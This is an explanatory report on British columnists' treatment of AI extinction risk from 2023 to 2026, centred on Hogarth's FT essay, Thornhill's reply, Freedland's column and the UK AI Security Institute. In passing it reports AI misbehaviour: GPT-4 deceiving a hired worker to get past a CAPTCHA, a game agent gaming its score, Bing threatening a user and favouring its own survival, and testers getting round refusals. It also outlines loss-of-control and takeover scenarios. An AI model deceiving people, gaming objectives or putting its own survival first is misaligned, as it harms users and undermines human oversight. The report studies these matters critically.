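# British newspaper columnists on the risk of human extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

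## The newspapers, the kinds of article and the claim that AI could end humanity

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Computer scientists have written about machines that surpass their makers since at least the 1960s. British newspaper columnists took up the subject in 2023, when two public warnings drew many signatures and Bletchley Park hosted an international summit on AI safety.

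Two related terms are broader than human extinction. Existential risk is the chance of extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. AI catastrophe covers very large harms, whether or not everyone dies, including mass-casualty attacks and loss of control (AI systems pursuing goals that people can no longer correct or stop). A columnist who warns of catastrophe is therefore not necessarily predicting extinction.

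### The five newspapers

British newspapers are not bound by the impartiality rules for television and radio (Wring and Deacon, 2024, *When the Star aligned*), and most back a party at general elections. These endorsements are a quick guide to a paper's politics, though its columnists may hold different views.

The Guardian is a left-wing daily owned by the Scott Trust, and it endorsed Labour in 2024. Its website is free to read, but it asks readers for money. *At least 62 English language news publishers now have 100k+ online subs* (Tobitt, 2026), a ranking for the trade magazine Press Gazette, lists more than 1.4 million recurring Guardian supporters in March 2026. The paper's digital audience is above 20 million, so a Guardian column can reach far more people than pay for the paper.

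The Observer, a liberal Sunday paper, dates from 1791 and joined the Guardian's group in 1993. For most of the period its columns appeared on the Guardian's free website. In April 2025 Tortoise Media, a younger company best known for audio journalism, bought the paper for cash and shares. Press Gazette reported that the two sides had agreed the deal while staff were on strike against it, and that the Scott Trust would take a 9% stake in Tortoise. The new owner introduced the paper's first paywall that November, at £16 a month (Ponsford, 2025, *Observer launches first paywall and ditches Guardian-era masthead*).

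The Times and the Sunday Times count here as one title because they share a subscription and an owner, Rupert Murdoch's News Corp. Together with the *Times Literary Supplement*, they had 659,000 digital subscribers at the end of 2025. Both are loosely centre-right. At the 2024 general election, for example, the Sunday Times endorsed Labour and the Times endorsed no party (Ponsford, Tobitt and Maher, 2024, *General election 2024 endorsements*).

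The Telegraph is the only paper to have endorsed the Conservatives at every general election since 1945, according to Tobitt and Maher (2024), in *General election 2024 press endorsements*. Lloyds Bank took control of it in June 2023 to recover debts from the Barclay family, and a sale to a group backed by the United Arab Emirates failed after a newsroom revolt and a change in the law. The German publisher Axel Springer completed a £575 million purchase on 30 June 2026 and promised "AI-powered transformation", as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Axel Springer promises ‘AI-powered transformation’ as it completes Telegraph deal*. Nearly every Telegraph column on AI catastrophe before that summer therefore predates the present owner. The paper's publisher had 842,000 digital subscriptions at the end of 2024.

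The Financial Times belongs to the Japanese media group Nikkei and sells business and political news to an international readership. In 2024 it had 1.35 million paying digital subscribers. In its election leader that year, it stated its belief in liberal democracy, free trade and private enterprise, and backed Labour. A standard digital subscription cost £468 a year in January 2026, the highest price in a comparison by Press Gazette (2026).

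### Columns, guest essays, leaders and news reports

The Guardian Foundation's *Types of Stories* (2024) defines a news report as an article that gives the key facts in the third person and leaves out the writer's opinion. A report that a famous scientist fears extinction therefore does not commit the reporter or the newspaper to that view. A leader, or editorial, is an anonymous article giving the newspaper's own opinion, and all the election endorsements mentioned above appeared in leaders. Brown, who has written leaders for every London broadsheet except the Financial Times, likens them in *What, exactly, is the point of a leader column?* (2025) to a cryptocurrency, which is worth something only as long as people believe in it.

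A column is signed and appears regularly, usually every week or two. Readers get to know the writer and can see over several years whether an opinion lasted. A guest essay is also signed, but its author is an outsider with no regular slot. *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* explains that the form is meant to let people who are not journalists speak to readers directly, often against the views of the paper's own columnists and editorials.

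The distinction between columns and guest essays matters more than usual for this subject, because the best-known British article on it, Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" in the Financial Times of April 2023, was a guest essay by a technology investor. It is good evidence of what the paper's editors thought worth printing, but no evidence of what its columnists believed.

### The argument in four steps

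The case for extinction risk combines four claims: AI systems will become more capable than people, developers cannot yet reliably set these systems' goals, competition discourages anyone from waiting, and people could permanently lose control of such systems. A columnist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting any one of these claims, so it is useful to identify which one a column disputes.

The claim about capability usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and ends at superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. AI is supposed to get from one to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Brookings' *Are AI existential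 risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, sets out this reasoning but doubts that the risk is urgent. It argues that exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite system, and cites a survey published in March 2025 in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even a technician's level. That last objection is much weaker now, because AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

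Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, and small failures are easy to find. Brookings describes an agent that developers trained to score points in a racing video game, assuming that a high score would mean winning. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In another experiment, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 hired a worker to get it past a test designed to keep out machines and, though nobody had asked it to lie, told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

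One reply is that AI systems are tools, with no purposes except those that people give them. Brookings accepts this but argues that a badly described task is enough to do the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system whose only instruction is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else, and since people would try to stop it, it has a reason to protect itself from them, even without malice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argues that a capable system works out intermediate goals for itself, and that survival is useful for almost any final goal. The two sides dispute whether a clumsy agent in a racing game is good evidence about a superintelligence.

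In this argument, companies and governments build dangerous AI because they are competing. *Mind games* (2023), an article by a former Downing Street adviser in the weekly magazine The Spectator, describes developers who know the risks but cannot slow down, because each fears becoming irrelevant if the others carry on. The same logic applies between states. In both cases, the race can continue without anyone intending harm, because each rival doubts that the others would stop.

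The claim that people could lose control for good is the hardest to test. Experiments on weaker systems can show that they deceive or disobey, but the experimenters can still switch them off. A more capable system might foresee an attempt to switch it off and prevent it, and people would not get a second try. Permanent loss of control would lead to extinction only if the system also sought resources that people need to live or treated people as a threat worth removing. Bostrom's paper-clip maker does both. A reader could accept the argument up to this point and still think that some humans would survive, in which case the right term is existential risk.

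### The separate route through misuse

People could also cause an AI catastrophe on purpose. Aligning an AI system more closely with its user's wishes would not help in this case, because the danger is that the system does exactly what its user wants. The Spectator article cites an AI that, in a few hours, rediscovered banned chemical warfare agents and proposed 40,000 further candidate toxins. It also cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told the US Senate in July 2023 that language models could already help with key steps towards a biological weapon. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included AI-designed bioweapons in his own list of dangers.

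Misuse involves fewer assumptions than loss of control. It requires a capable system and a murderous person with the means to act on its advice, but not superintelligence or a machine whose aims conflict with ours. It is also easier to imagine misuse causing a disaster short of extinction, since an engineered epidemic could kill millions without killing everyone. For both reasons, a writer may take misuse seriously and think loss of control far-fetched.

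### Two public warnings in 2023

On 29 March 2023, an open letter brought a version of the argument to newspaper readers around the world. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated a week earlier, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. It eventually collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Bengio and Elon Musk, and many headlines named Musk.

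The letter never uses the word "extinction". It includes the question of whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization" alongside others about propaganda and the automation of jobs, so a columnist could respond to almost any part of the letter.

The second warning, published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence. It said that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI ought to rank with preventing pandemics and nuclear war among the world's priorities. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept it short because they thought people found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind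 and Anthropic, three companies then building the most advanced systems. Meta's leaders did not sign.

The sentence gives no probability or date and proposes no policy. It also leaves out the reasoning, so readers had to decide how far to trust the people who signed it. That was hard because some signatories had both the deepest knowledge of the technology and the most money at stake in it. Readers could not tell from the sentence alone whether these signatories were making a confession or advertising the power of their products.

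### The Bletchley Park summit

The British government, led by the Conservative Rishi Sunak, held what it called the first summit of its kind on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a joint declaration on the first day. A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, not including China, along with the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's xAI.

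The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) goes quite far for a diplomatic text, saying that the most advanced models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It separates "intentional misuse" from problems of control and alignment, the two routes set out above, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. The word "extinction" does not appear here either. Other paragraphs deal with bias, privacy and fairness, so a writer who thought talk of catastrophe distracted from present harms could also quote the declaration.

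The signatories promised research and cooperation but recognised that their national approaches might differ. They did not agree to any binding limits on companies. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and Bengio was to lead an international report on the state of the science.

The summit probably appealed to British columnists because those who cover politics write about what the government is doing that week, and for two days it was hosting ministers and technology executives to discuss whether AI might cause a catastrophe. An argument that had come largely from American companies and campaigners was now also a question about Sunak's judgement. The date was also public in advance, which suits columnists with a weekly deadline. The Spectator article appeared on 28 October, four days before the summit opened.

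### What counts as a recurring theme

In the rest of this report, AI catastrophe is a recurring theme for a columnist only if they have argued about it at length in at least three columns, spread over at least two calendar years. Arguing that the danger is exaggerated counts as much as warning about it. The threshold excludes columnists who wrote about the subject once, for example because of a summit, and never returned to it.

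Judith Crale is an invented columnist. In June 2023 she devotes a column to the extinction statement and urges ministers to act on it. In November she complains that the Bletchley declaration will not prevent loss of control. During 2024 she writes at length about AI and graduate jobs, and jokes about killer robots in a piece on rail strikes. In March 2025 she devotes a column to why she has become less afraid. Crale passes because of what she wrote in June 2023, November 2023 and March 2025. The 2024 pieces don't count, because one is about jobs and the other mentions killer robots only as a joke.

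If her change of heart had come in December 2023, she would not meet the threshold, because all three columns would fall in one year. She would also miss it if the March 2025 piece were an unsigned leader or a news interview with Hinton, since neither is a column. The threshold is rough. A writer could meet it with three columns published between December and January, but not with two careful columns several years apart.

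## The Financial Times essays against a race to God-like AI

On 13 April 2023, two weeks after the pause letter, the Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's guest essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Hogarth (2023) argued that a few companies were competing to build a machine that could destroy humanity, that they did not know how to make it safe, and that governments should intervene. He had signed the letter, but he wanted more than a temporary halt and proposed taking the most ambitious research away from the companies.

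### A dinner in London

The essay begins in February 2023, at a dinner party in an AI researcher's penthouse. Hogarth asked one of the guests, whom he describes only as someone who had made important contributions to the industry, how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the guest answered. When Hogarth asked the guest whether he shouldn't be warning people, he seemed to be struggling with the responsibility but also swept along by the pace of the work. Hogarth went home, thought about his four-year-old, and grew angry that a small group of private companies could make decisions affecting everyone alive without democratic oversight.

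The guest's remark is weak evidence about AGI, because readers cannot ask him for his reasons and no later event could prove him wrong, since he said only that AGI was possible. Hogarth added that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. In *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, published a week later, Thornhill (2023) reported that another unnamed insider, the founder of a leading AI company, thought ultra-intelligent machines might still be a few conceptual breakthroughs away.

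The dinner is more useful for showing Hogarth's place in the industry, since he writes that when he says "they" about the people racing to build AGI, he really means "we". He had studied engineering at Cambridge, where in 2005 he built a system that labelled images of breast-cancer biopsies. Since 2014 he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, and in 2021 he launched a venture capital fund, Plural. His holdings included shares in Anthropic and in Helsing, a European company that makes AI for defence. He also wrote the annual "State of AI" report with another investor, Nathan Benaich. He therefore had contacts and data that most newspaper writers lacked, and a financial stake in the industry he was criticising.

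### How AGI became God-like AI

Hogarth calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "God-like AI" because he thinks "a three-letter acronym" is too small for what the companies are building. He defines it as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He says it does not exist yet and nobody can predict when it will. He warns that it could be beyond our control or understanding, and that it could make the human race obsolete or destroy it.

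Hogarth renames AGI "God-like AI" without adequately arguing that one would lead to the other. At the dinner, AGI meant a system that could generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that people can. A few paragraphs later he describes the same thing as a superintelligence, and the guest's "from now onwards" seems to apply to that too, though the guest was answering a question about AGI. Recursive self-improvement might carry a system from one level to the other, but Hogarth mentions it only in his last paragraph, where he predicts that someone will eventually work out how to "cut us out of the loop". Halfway through, he concedes that much of the disagreement about regulation depends on whether AGI turns out to be God-like or merely human-level. The step matters because someone who expects AGI to stop near human level has much less reason to fear extinction.

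### Computing power, money and staff

Hogarth's figures on computing power are his most solid evidence. According to his table, training the largest AI model took 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetical operations in 2012 and 10<sup>24</sup> in 2022, a hundred-million-fold increase, or a doubling about every four and a half months. (He gives the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, when it should be total operations, but this doesn't affect the trend.) The training data grew much less, from 150 gigabytes of labelled images to 45,000 gigabytes. He exaggerates in calling the larger figure "the entire internet", since that much data would fit on a few hard drives.

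Over the same decade, AI went from recognising everyday images at a beginner's level to passing the American bar and medical licensing exams and writing 40 per cent of a software engineer's code. Hogarth argues that such gains come in jumps. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on the bar exam, and its successor GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. Ranks exaggerate this change, because most candidates' marks are close together and a moderate improvement overtakes many of them. Still, nobody at OpenAI had programmed the model to pass the bar exam, and the next increase in scale might bring other abilities that nobody programmed.

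He also forecast that models trained in 2024 would use as much as 100 times the computing power of the largest models of April 2023. The trend he described implies growth of about six times a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes two and a half years. He therefore expected growth to speed up sharply, and gave new chips and more money from investors as the reasons.

He compares the $23 million that DeepMind, then the only AGI start-up, received in 2012 with the $20 billion that at least eight organisations received in 2023. The average per organisation rose more than a hundredfold.

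The staff numbers come from the 2021 edition of his own report and were two years old when he used them. Fewer than 100 researchers worked on alignment across the main AGI laboratories. Alignment researchers made up 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind, about 7 per cent at OpenAI and 42 per cent at Anthropic. It is hard to say exactly who counts as an alignment researcher, but no sensible definition would close a gap that large at the two biggest laboratories.

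A head count shows that companies were neglecting alignment, though, but it doesn't show that alignment is difficult. If neglect were the only problem, governments could pay for more researchers and let the rest of the industry carry on. Hogarth argues separately that alignment is difficult. He writes that engineers grow these systems instead of programming them, and cannot explain how the inputs lead to the outputs. He calls the progress in alignment so far "mostly cosmetic". Training had taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful questions, but determined testers kept finding ways round such refusals.

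### Why the companies carry on

Hogarth attributes three motives to the companies' leaders, based on conversations with them and their public statements: they believe that success would be hugely good for humanity, they have persuaded themselves that everyone will be better off if their own organisation is the one in control, and they want to be remembered. He later writes that money is driving the race "for now", which is a fourth motive and perhaps the easiest to document.

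Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, ahead of an engineered pathogen. In 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer to the New York Times, saying that technology happens because it is possible, and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday. In early 2023 Altman said that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us".

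These remarks show that the leaders knew of the danger and went ahead. Advertising is a poor explanation in Legg's case, because he was speaking when DeepMind was about a year old and had no famous product to promote. The remarks do not show why the leaders went ahead, and for that readers depend on Hogarth's judgement of people he knows. They also depend on him for the claim that matters most to his policy. He reports that many of these people admit in private that they have not found a way to slow down together, and he believes they would sincerely welcome governments stepping in.

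### Hearings, an island and a Cern for AI

Some of Hogarth's remedies could have started at once. He wanted legislators to question the leaders of AI companies under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI, with independent experts there to cross-examine them. Legislators should also ask for a complete record of the security problems found in testing. He wanted employees to put the same questions to their bosses, and the companies to coordinate or even merge, as OpenAI's charter allows. He also thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips, because several laboratories were still waiting for the hardware to train their next models.

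For the longer term, he proposed that governments treat narrow, useful AI like a new drug, which has to pass clinical trials. They would treat God-like AI like "gain-of-function" research on viruses, which he describes as subject to strict international regulation and occasional moratoria. In the most drastic version, which he calls the Island, experts would work on God-like AI inside one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Any other attempt to build it would be illegal, and nobody could sell the result until it was "provably safe". His precedent is Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, which several governments have run together for almost 70 years.

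The condition "provably safe" is much stricter than it looks, because Hogarth says elsewhere that research on large language models is in a "pre-scientific period" and that nobody can demonstrate in advance what the models will do. Until someone can, no system could leave the Island, and the plan amounts to an indefinite ban on commercial God-like AI. Cern is also only a partial precedent. It shows that governments can share an expensive laboratory, but it has never had to stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator.

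Near the end of the essay he writes about his younger sister Rosemary, a doctor who was diagnosed with an incurable brain tumour in 2012. She kept working for as long as she could and died in 2015, while her family hoped for a new treatment. "I understand why people want to believe," he says of those who expect a superhuman intelligence to cure cancer. This is the most honest part of the essay, because slowing AI could delay cures and he has lost someone who needed one. But he never says how likely he thinks extinction is, so readers cannot weigh the danger against the cures they might lose. His plan would also sacrifice less than this passage implies, because work on narrow systems such as AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, could continue under the rules for drugs.

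### Does "slow down" follow?

Four of Hogarth's premises, on capability, alignment, competition and loss of control, match those in the general case for extinction risk, except that he expects the capability soon. To conclude that AI companies should slow down, he needs a fifth premise, that governments can slow all of them down and that the extra time would make the outcome safer.

The evidence that AI was improving quickly is good, but the claim that God-like AI would arrive "soon" relies on the opinions of the dinner guest and people like him. The claim about alignment is the strongest of the five, partly because it doesn't depend on private conversations. Jan Leike, who led alignment at OpenAI, wrote publicly in March 2023 that "we don't understand how it works" and asked whether it was wise to rush language models into the whole economy. He had nothing obvious to gain by saying this.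 Days later, OpenAI connected GPT-4 to a large range of outside software.

Hogarth supports the claim that misaligned AI could kill everyone with a thought experiment from a 2021 lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic and, knowing the risk of careless instructions, specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. Russell's example shows how a careful list of requirements can leave out something vital. It also assumes that nobody tests the catalyst on a small scale first. A system clever enough to invent the catalyst would surely know that people need oxygen, so the real worry is that it would not care. The thought experiment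 cannot show whether that is likely, which is again a question about alignment.

Experts also disagree about the risk, and Hogarth gives the example of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter, while Yann LeCun mocked it and called people with such fears "doomers". Geoffrey Hinton, whose view was between theirs, said extinction was "not inconceivable".

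The investment figures alone make it plausible that competition keeps everyone in the race, and the private admissions Hogarth reports fit with this. The last premise is the weakest, because a slowdown in America and Britain helps little if China carries on. Hogarth replies that he doubts the Communist Party would let a Chinese company build anything more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that he thinks American restrictions on chips will prevent China from racing ahead. But the party's distrust of private companies would not stop a project run by the state. And even if China cannot overtake, it can still follow closely, which may make the leaders too afraid to slow down.

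He says even less about how the extra time would help. Alignment researchers need models to work on, and his own example of their work is the training of GPT-4. If models stop improving, some alignment research might stall too.

Hogarth's best argument for delay is a comparison with the first nuclear test in 1945. Before the test, someone asked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and Emil Konopinski and other Manhattan Project physicists calculated that this was almost impossible. No one can do the equivalent calculation for a large AI model. If a project might kill everyone and nobody can work out the odds, waiting is reasonable even for someone who suspects the odds are low. That supports slowing down until the science improves, provided somebody is paid to improve it. The case for giving a single international laboratory a monopoly also requires assumptions about who would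 run it and whether anyone could enforce the ban.

### The reception

Longreads, a website that recommends long articles, told its readers not to miss the essay. Its editor praised the essay's combination of expertise with a "frank and unexpectedly personal perspective" and called it insightful "but also terrifying". The technology site Futurism put more emphasis on Hogarth's investing. In *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Al-Sibai called him a "serial AI investor" and then an "AI mega-investor". The article also restated the dinner guest's remark more strongly, as a claim that we are on the brink of AGI.

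Al-Sibai did not accuse Hogarth of talking up his own field, but others were already making that charge against the pause letter he had signed. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had replied that dangerous God-like AI was "hype" which companies used to attract attention and capital, and Hogarth quotes this reply himself. An investor with shares in Anthropic is an obvious target for this charge, because people will pay more for shares in AI companies if they believe that AI is about to become all-powerful.

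His remedies do not fit the charge of self-interest well. He proposed turning the leading companies, including the one he part-owned, into a non-commercial body like Cern, and it is difficult to see how shareholders would profit from that. He also promised to stop investing in companies that added to the race. Self-interest may still have played a smaller part, since he planned to keep backing start-ups in alignment and narrow AI, which would have done well under his rules. His financial interests do not affect the figures on computing power, which readers could check, but they matter more for his accounts of private conversations, which readers had to take on trust.

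The Financial Times followed up with a column by John Thornhill on 20 April 2023. Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, had already written about Nick Bostrom and asked whether people could control AI. In the 2023 column, he was trying to help a policymaker who heard two groups of experts shouting at each other. He took his names for the groups from John Tasioulas, director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford. According to Tasioulas, the "safety crowd" tends to see the technology itself as the source of the problem and demands a technical solution, while the "ethics crowd" wants to look at AI in a much broader social and economic context. He thought they were mostly arguing about different things.

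Thornhill cited Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written in Time magazine that the most likely result of building superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and who would consider air strikes on data centres that defied a ban. Thornhill called this "hyperventilating talk". He contrasted it with the warnings of Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had said for years that large models concentrate corporate power, worsen inequality and pollute public information. He advised taking both sets of warnings seriously on different timescales, with regulators enforcing existing law on privacy, competition and human rights now and debating more radical ideas for the longer term.

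Hogarth does not fit into either of the two camps, though they are a useful first sketch. He fears extinction, as the safety camp does, but he blames private money and the lack of democratic oversight, and most of his remedies are political. He had described the same split a week before Thornhill did, and had argued that present and future harms overlap. He also quoted Gebru's advice to build systems for well-defined purposes: "Don't attempt to build a God." They agree on this, although he thinks the danger of such a god is real and she thinks it is hype.

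Thornhill's division by timescale has a similar difficulty. Bias and inequality will still be problems in twenty years, and God-like AI might arrive before a long debate is over if the dinner guest was right.

Thornhill did not share Hogarth's "deep fear", but he was fairly close to him on policy. He called the Cern plan "a smart idea", though he found it hard to imagine governments creating such a body quickly. He thought it "madness" to trust profit-driven companies alone to protect society while they pursued AGI, "however remote" the possibility.

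### From the essay to the AI Security Institute

Two months after Ian Hogarth's essay appeared, the UK government announced that he would chair a new taskforce for research on AI safety and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, press release, 18 June 2023). Ministers had modelled the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and had committed an initial £100 million to it in April. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models.

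There is no sign that the essay won him the job. The press release mentions his start-ups, his fund and the State of AI report, but not the essay. People worried about extinction still connected the essay with his appointment. *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced him as the author of the FT article and as someone who seemed to take existential risk seriously. It also passed on his appeal for recruits, in which he said he had "£100m to spend on AI safety" and an international conference to prepare for.

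In his April essay, he described himself as a small shareholder in Anthropic. When he was appointed in June, he went further to address the conflict of interest, agreeing to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4) or tools to make them safe.

Hogarth's task had also changed, because ministers wanted the taskforce to make AI safe while "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" it offered. The press release contains nothing about slowing down. In his statement there, Hogarth made only a milder point from the essay, that safety research was short of resources while capabilities accelerated.

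The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November, according to *Nate Burnikell*, the UK government's biography of an early staff member. Hogarth stayed on as chair. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected that the government was shifting its focus to the use of advanced AI in defence, even though weaknesses in these systems themselves threaten national security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists him as chair of the renamed institute, with a term ending on 9 December 2025.

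In his essay, Hogarth counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across all the main laboratories. By 2026 the AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical staff, though many of them test models and would not count as alignment researchers. Public funding has also grown from the original £100 million. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports £200 million at the last spending review and another £500 million in the Budget. The £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it will go to testing AI.

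The AI Security Institute's leadership changed in the same year. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, would be its director. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new role for the institute's chief technology officer.

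The institute remained interested in loss of control after its change of name. In November 2026 it sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter that returned to the two main worries of Hogarth's essay. Hogarth had called alignment "essentially an unsolved research problem". The institute wrote that safety techniques still had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In 2023 Hogarth had been impressed that AI could write 40 per cent of an engineer's code, and had ended by warning that someone would one day remove people from the work of improving AI. The institute now reported that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement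 had "come a lot closer in recent months".

Hogarth had also expected that only a catastrophe caused by misuse would make governments take the danger seriously. Burnham spoke a few days after a serious cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, but the attack was well short of a catastrophe. He called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He asked the companies to be open about the risks and offered them the institute's help with testing, but his proposals left them in control of the research.

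## The first columns, from spring 2023 to the Bletchley summit

Columnists on politics, economics and society joined the debate between Hogarth and Thornhill in May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. All four of the May articles below mention him. His resignation was easier to write about than computing power because it was the story of an eminent man changing his mind. The extinction statement of 30 May prompted more columns, and three columnists asked its signatories why they kept building the technology if it was so dangerous.

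### Jonathan Freedland in the Guardian

Jonathan Freedland published his column on 26 May 2023, four days before the extinction statement. The newsletter Ben's Bites carries the full text, and the Guardian Weekly ran a shorter version a week later as *The chilling battle with AI*.

Freedland begins with a technology writer's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. "You have to obey me, because I am your master," the bot told the writer, and it later said that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Freedland calls his reaction an "ick", and he distrusts it because moral philosophers try to put mere revulsion aside and new technologies often frighten people at first. He also notes that AI had just helped scientists discover an antibiotic that kills a lethal superbug. He remains afraid because "those who know it best fear it most".

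The transcript is poor evidence that the bot wanted to survive. A language model continues a text plausibly, and stories about computers are full of threats, as Freedland half concedes when he wonders whether Bing had absorbed too much B-movie science fiction. The transcript does show that Microsoft had released a product that threatened its users, presumably without meaning to. Freedland's argument therefore depends on the experts, and he is careless about them. He lists "the people behind ChatGPT" among the signatories of the pause letter, but OpenAI's leaders did not sign it. He also leaves out equally expert doubters such as Yann LeCun.

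Freedland writes that the experts fear a leap to AGI, which he describes as a system that no longer relies on people's prompts and develops its own goals. AGI in the usual sense might still depend on instructions, so by defining it this way Freedland assumes one of the things he needs to prove.

His list of dangers starts with jobs and student essays, then moves to worse ones. Hinton had told people not to assume that Putin would refrain from making hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. That Monday, a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon had unsettled the American stock market, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned that people might fight whole wars over illusions that machines created. The list ends with an AI that kills everyone because people are in the way of its goal. Only this last danger involves loss of control, since Putin's robots would be doing what he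 wanted and the Pentagon photograph could be made without AGI.

Freedland relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky to explain how software might kill everyone. Laboratories will make proteins to order from an emailed DNA sequence, so an AI with only an internet connection could get people to build artificial life forms for it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine without a body is harmless. But making a living organism is much harder than making a protein, and making one that kills everybody is much harder still. Freedland says only that it would "surely not pose too steep a challenge".

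He then argues against fatalism. Ethics laws stopped research on human cloning. Governments control chemical weapons, however imperfectly, and after 1945 they rebuilt the international order to contain nuclear weapons. He suggests a pause for AI, although he jokes that it could take six months just to organise the meeting. Governments could also limit the computing power and data companies use in training, and keep biotechnology, nuclear know-how and people's personal details out of that data. The "simplest of all" measures would be to demand transparency from the companies and make every bot reveal that it is a bot.

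Withholding biological knowledge from a chatbot would make it less useful to someone planning a murder. It might not stop a system that could work out the missing science for itself, and an AI that knew no biology or chemistry could not find antibiotics. Governments could address the second problem by licensing specialised systems for medicine, much as Hogarth had proposed. Requiring bots to disclose that they are bots would help against swindlers who use them to pose as people. It would do little about the Pentagon photograph, which did not involve a bot posing as a person, and an AI prepared to kill everyone would be unlikely to obey the rule.

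The Guardian (2023) itself pointed out a weakness in the nuclear precedent, in a leader published in the week of the Bletchley summit. It noted that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to acquire, whereas AI can distribute enormous power quite cheaply. That is true of using a finished model, but training the largest ones takes vast numbers of scarce chips. Of Freedland's remedies, the limit on computing power therefore most resembles controls on uranium.

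Freedland ends by calling AI another challenge to democracy, after the 2008 financial crisis and the climate emergency. "But we are still in charge of our fate," he writes, adding that people have no time to waste if they want to stay in charge. He does not say how democracies would constrain anyone else, which is a gap in his argument because Putin is one of his main villains.

### Do machines need evolved motives?

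The Guardian published a letter objecting that machines lack evolved motives. The reasoning is presumably that animals want to survive and dominate because ancestors with those desires left more offspring. On this view, a computer has no such ancestors, so it has no reason to seek power or fear being switched off, however clever it becomes.

This is a good reply to the Bing transcript and to Freedland's claim that AGI would develop its own goals, for which he offers no mechanism. It works less well against his story about an AI whose goal makes people an obstacle, because somebody may have given the AI that goal. In an April 2023 article on the website of the think tank CIRSD, the historian Niall Ferguson describes an AI that we tell to halt climate change and that "concludes that annihilating Homo sapiens is the optimal solution". Like Bostrom's paper-clip maker, this AI would kill people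 without hating them or having a survival instinct.

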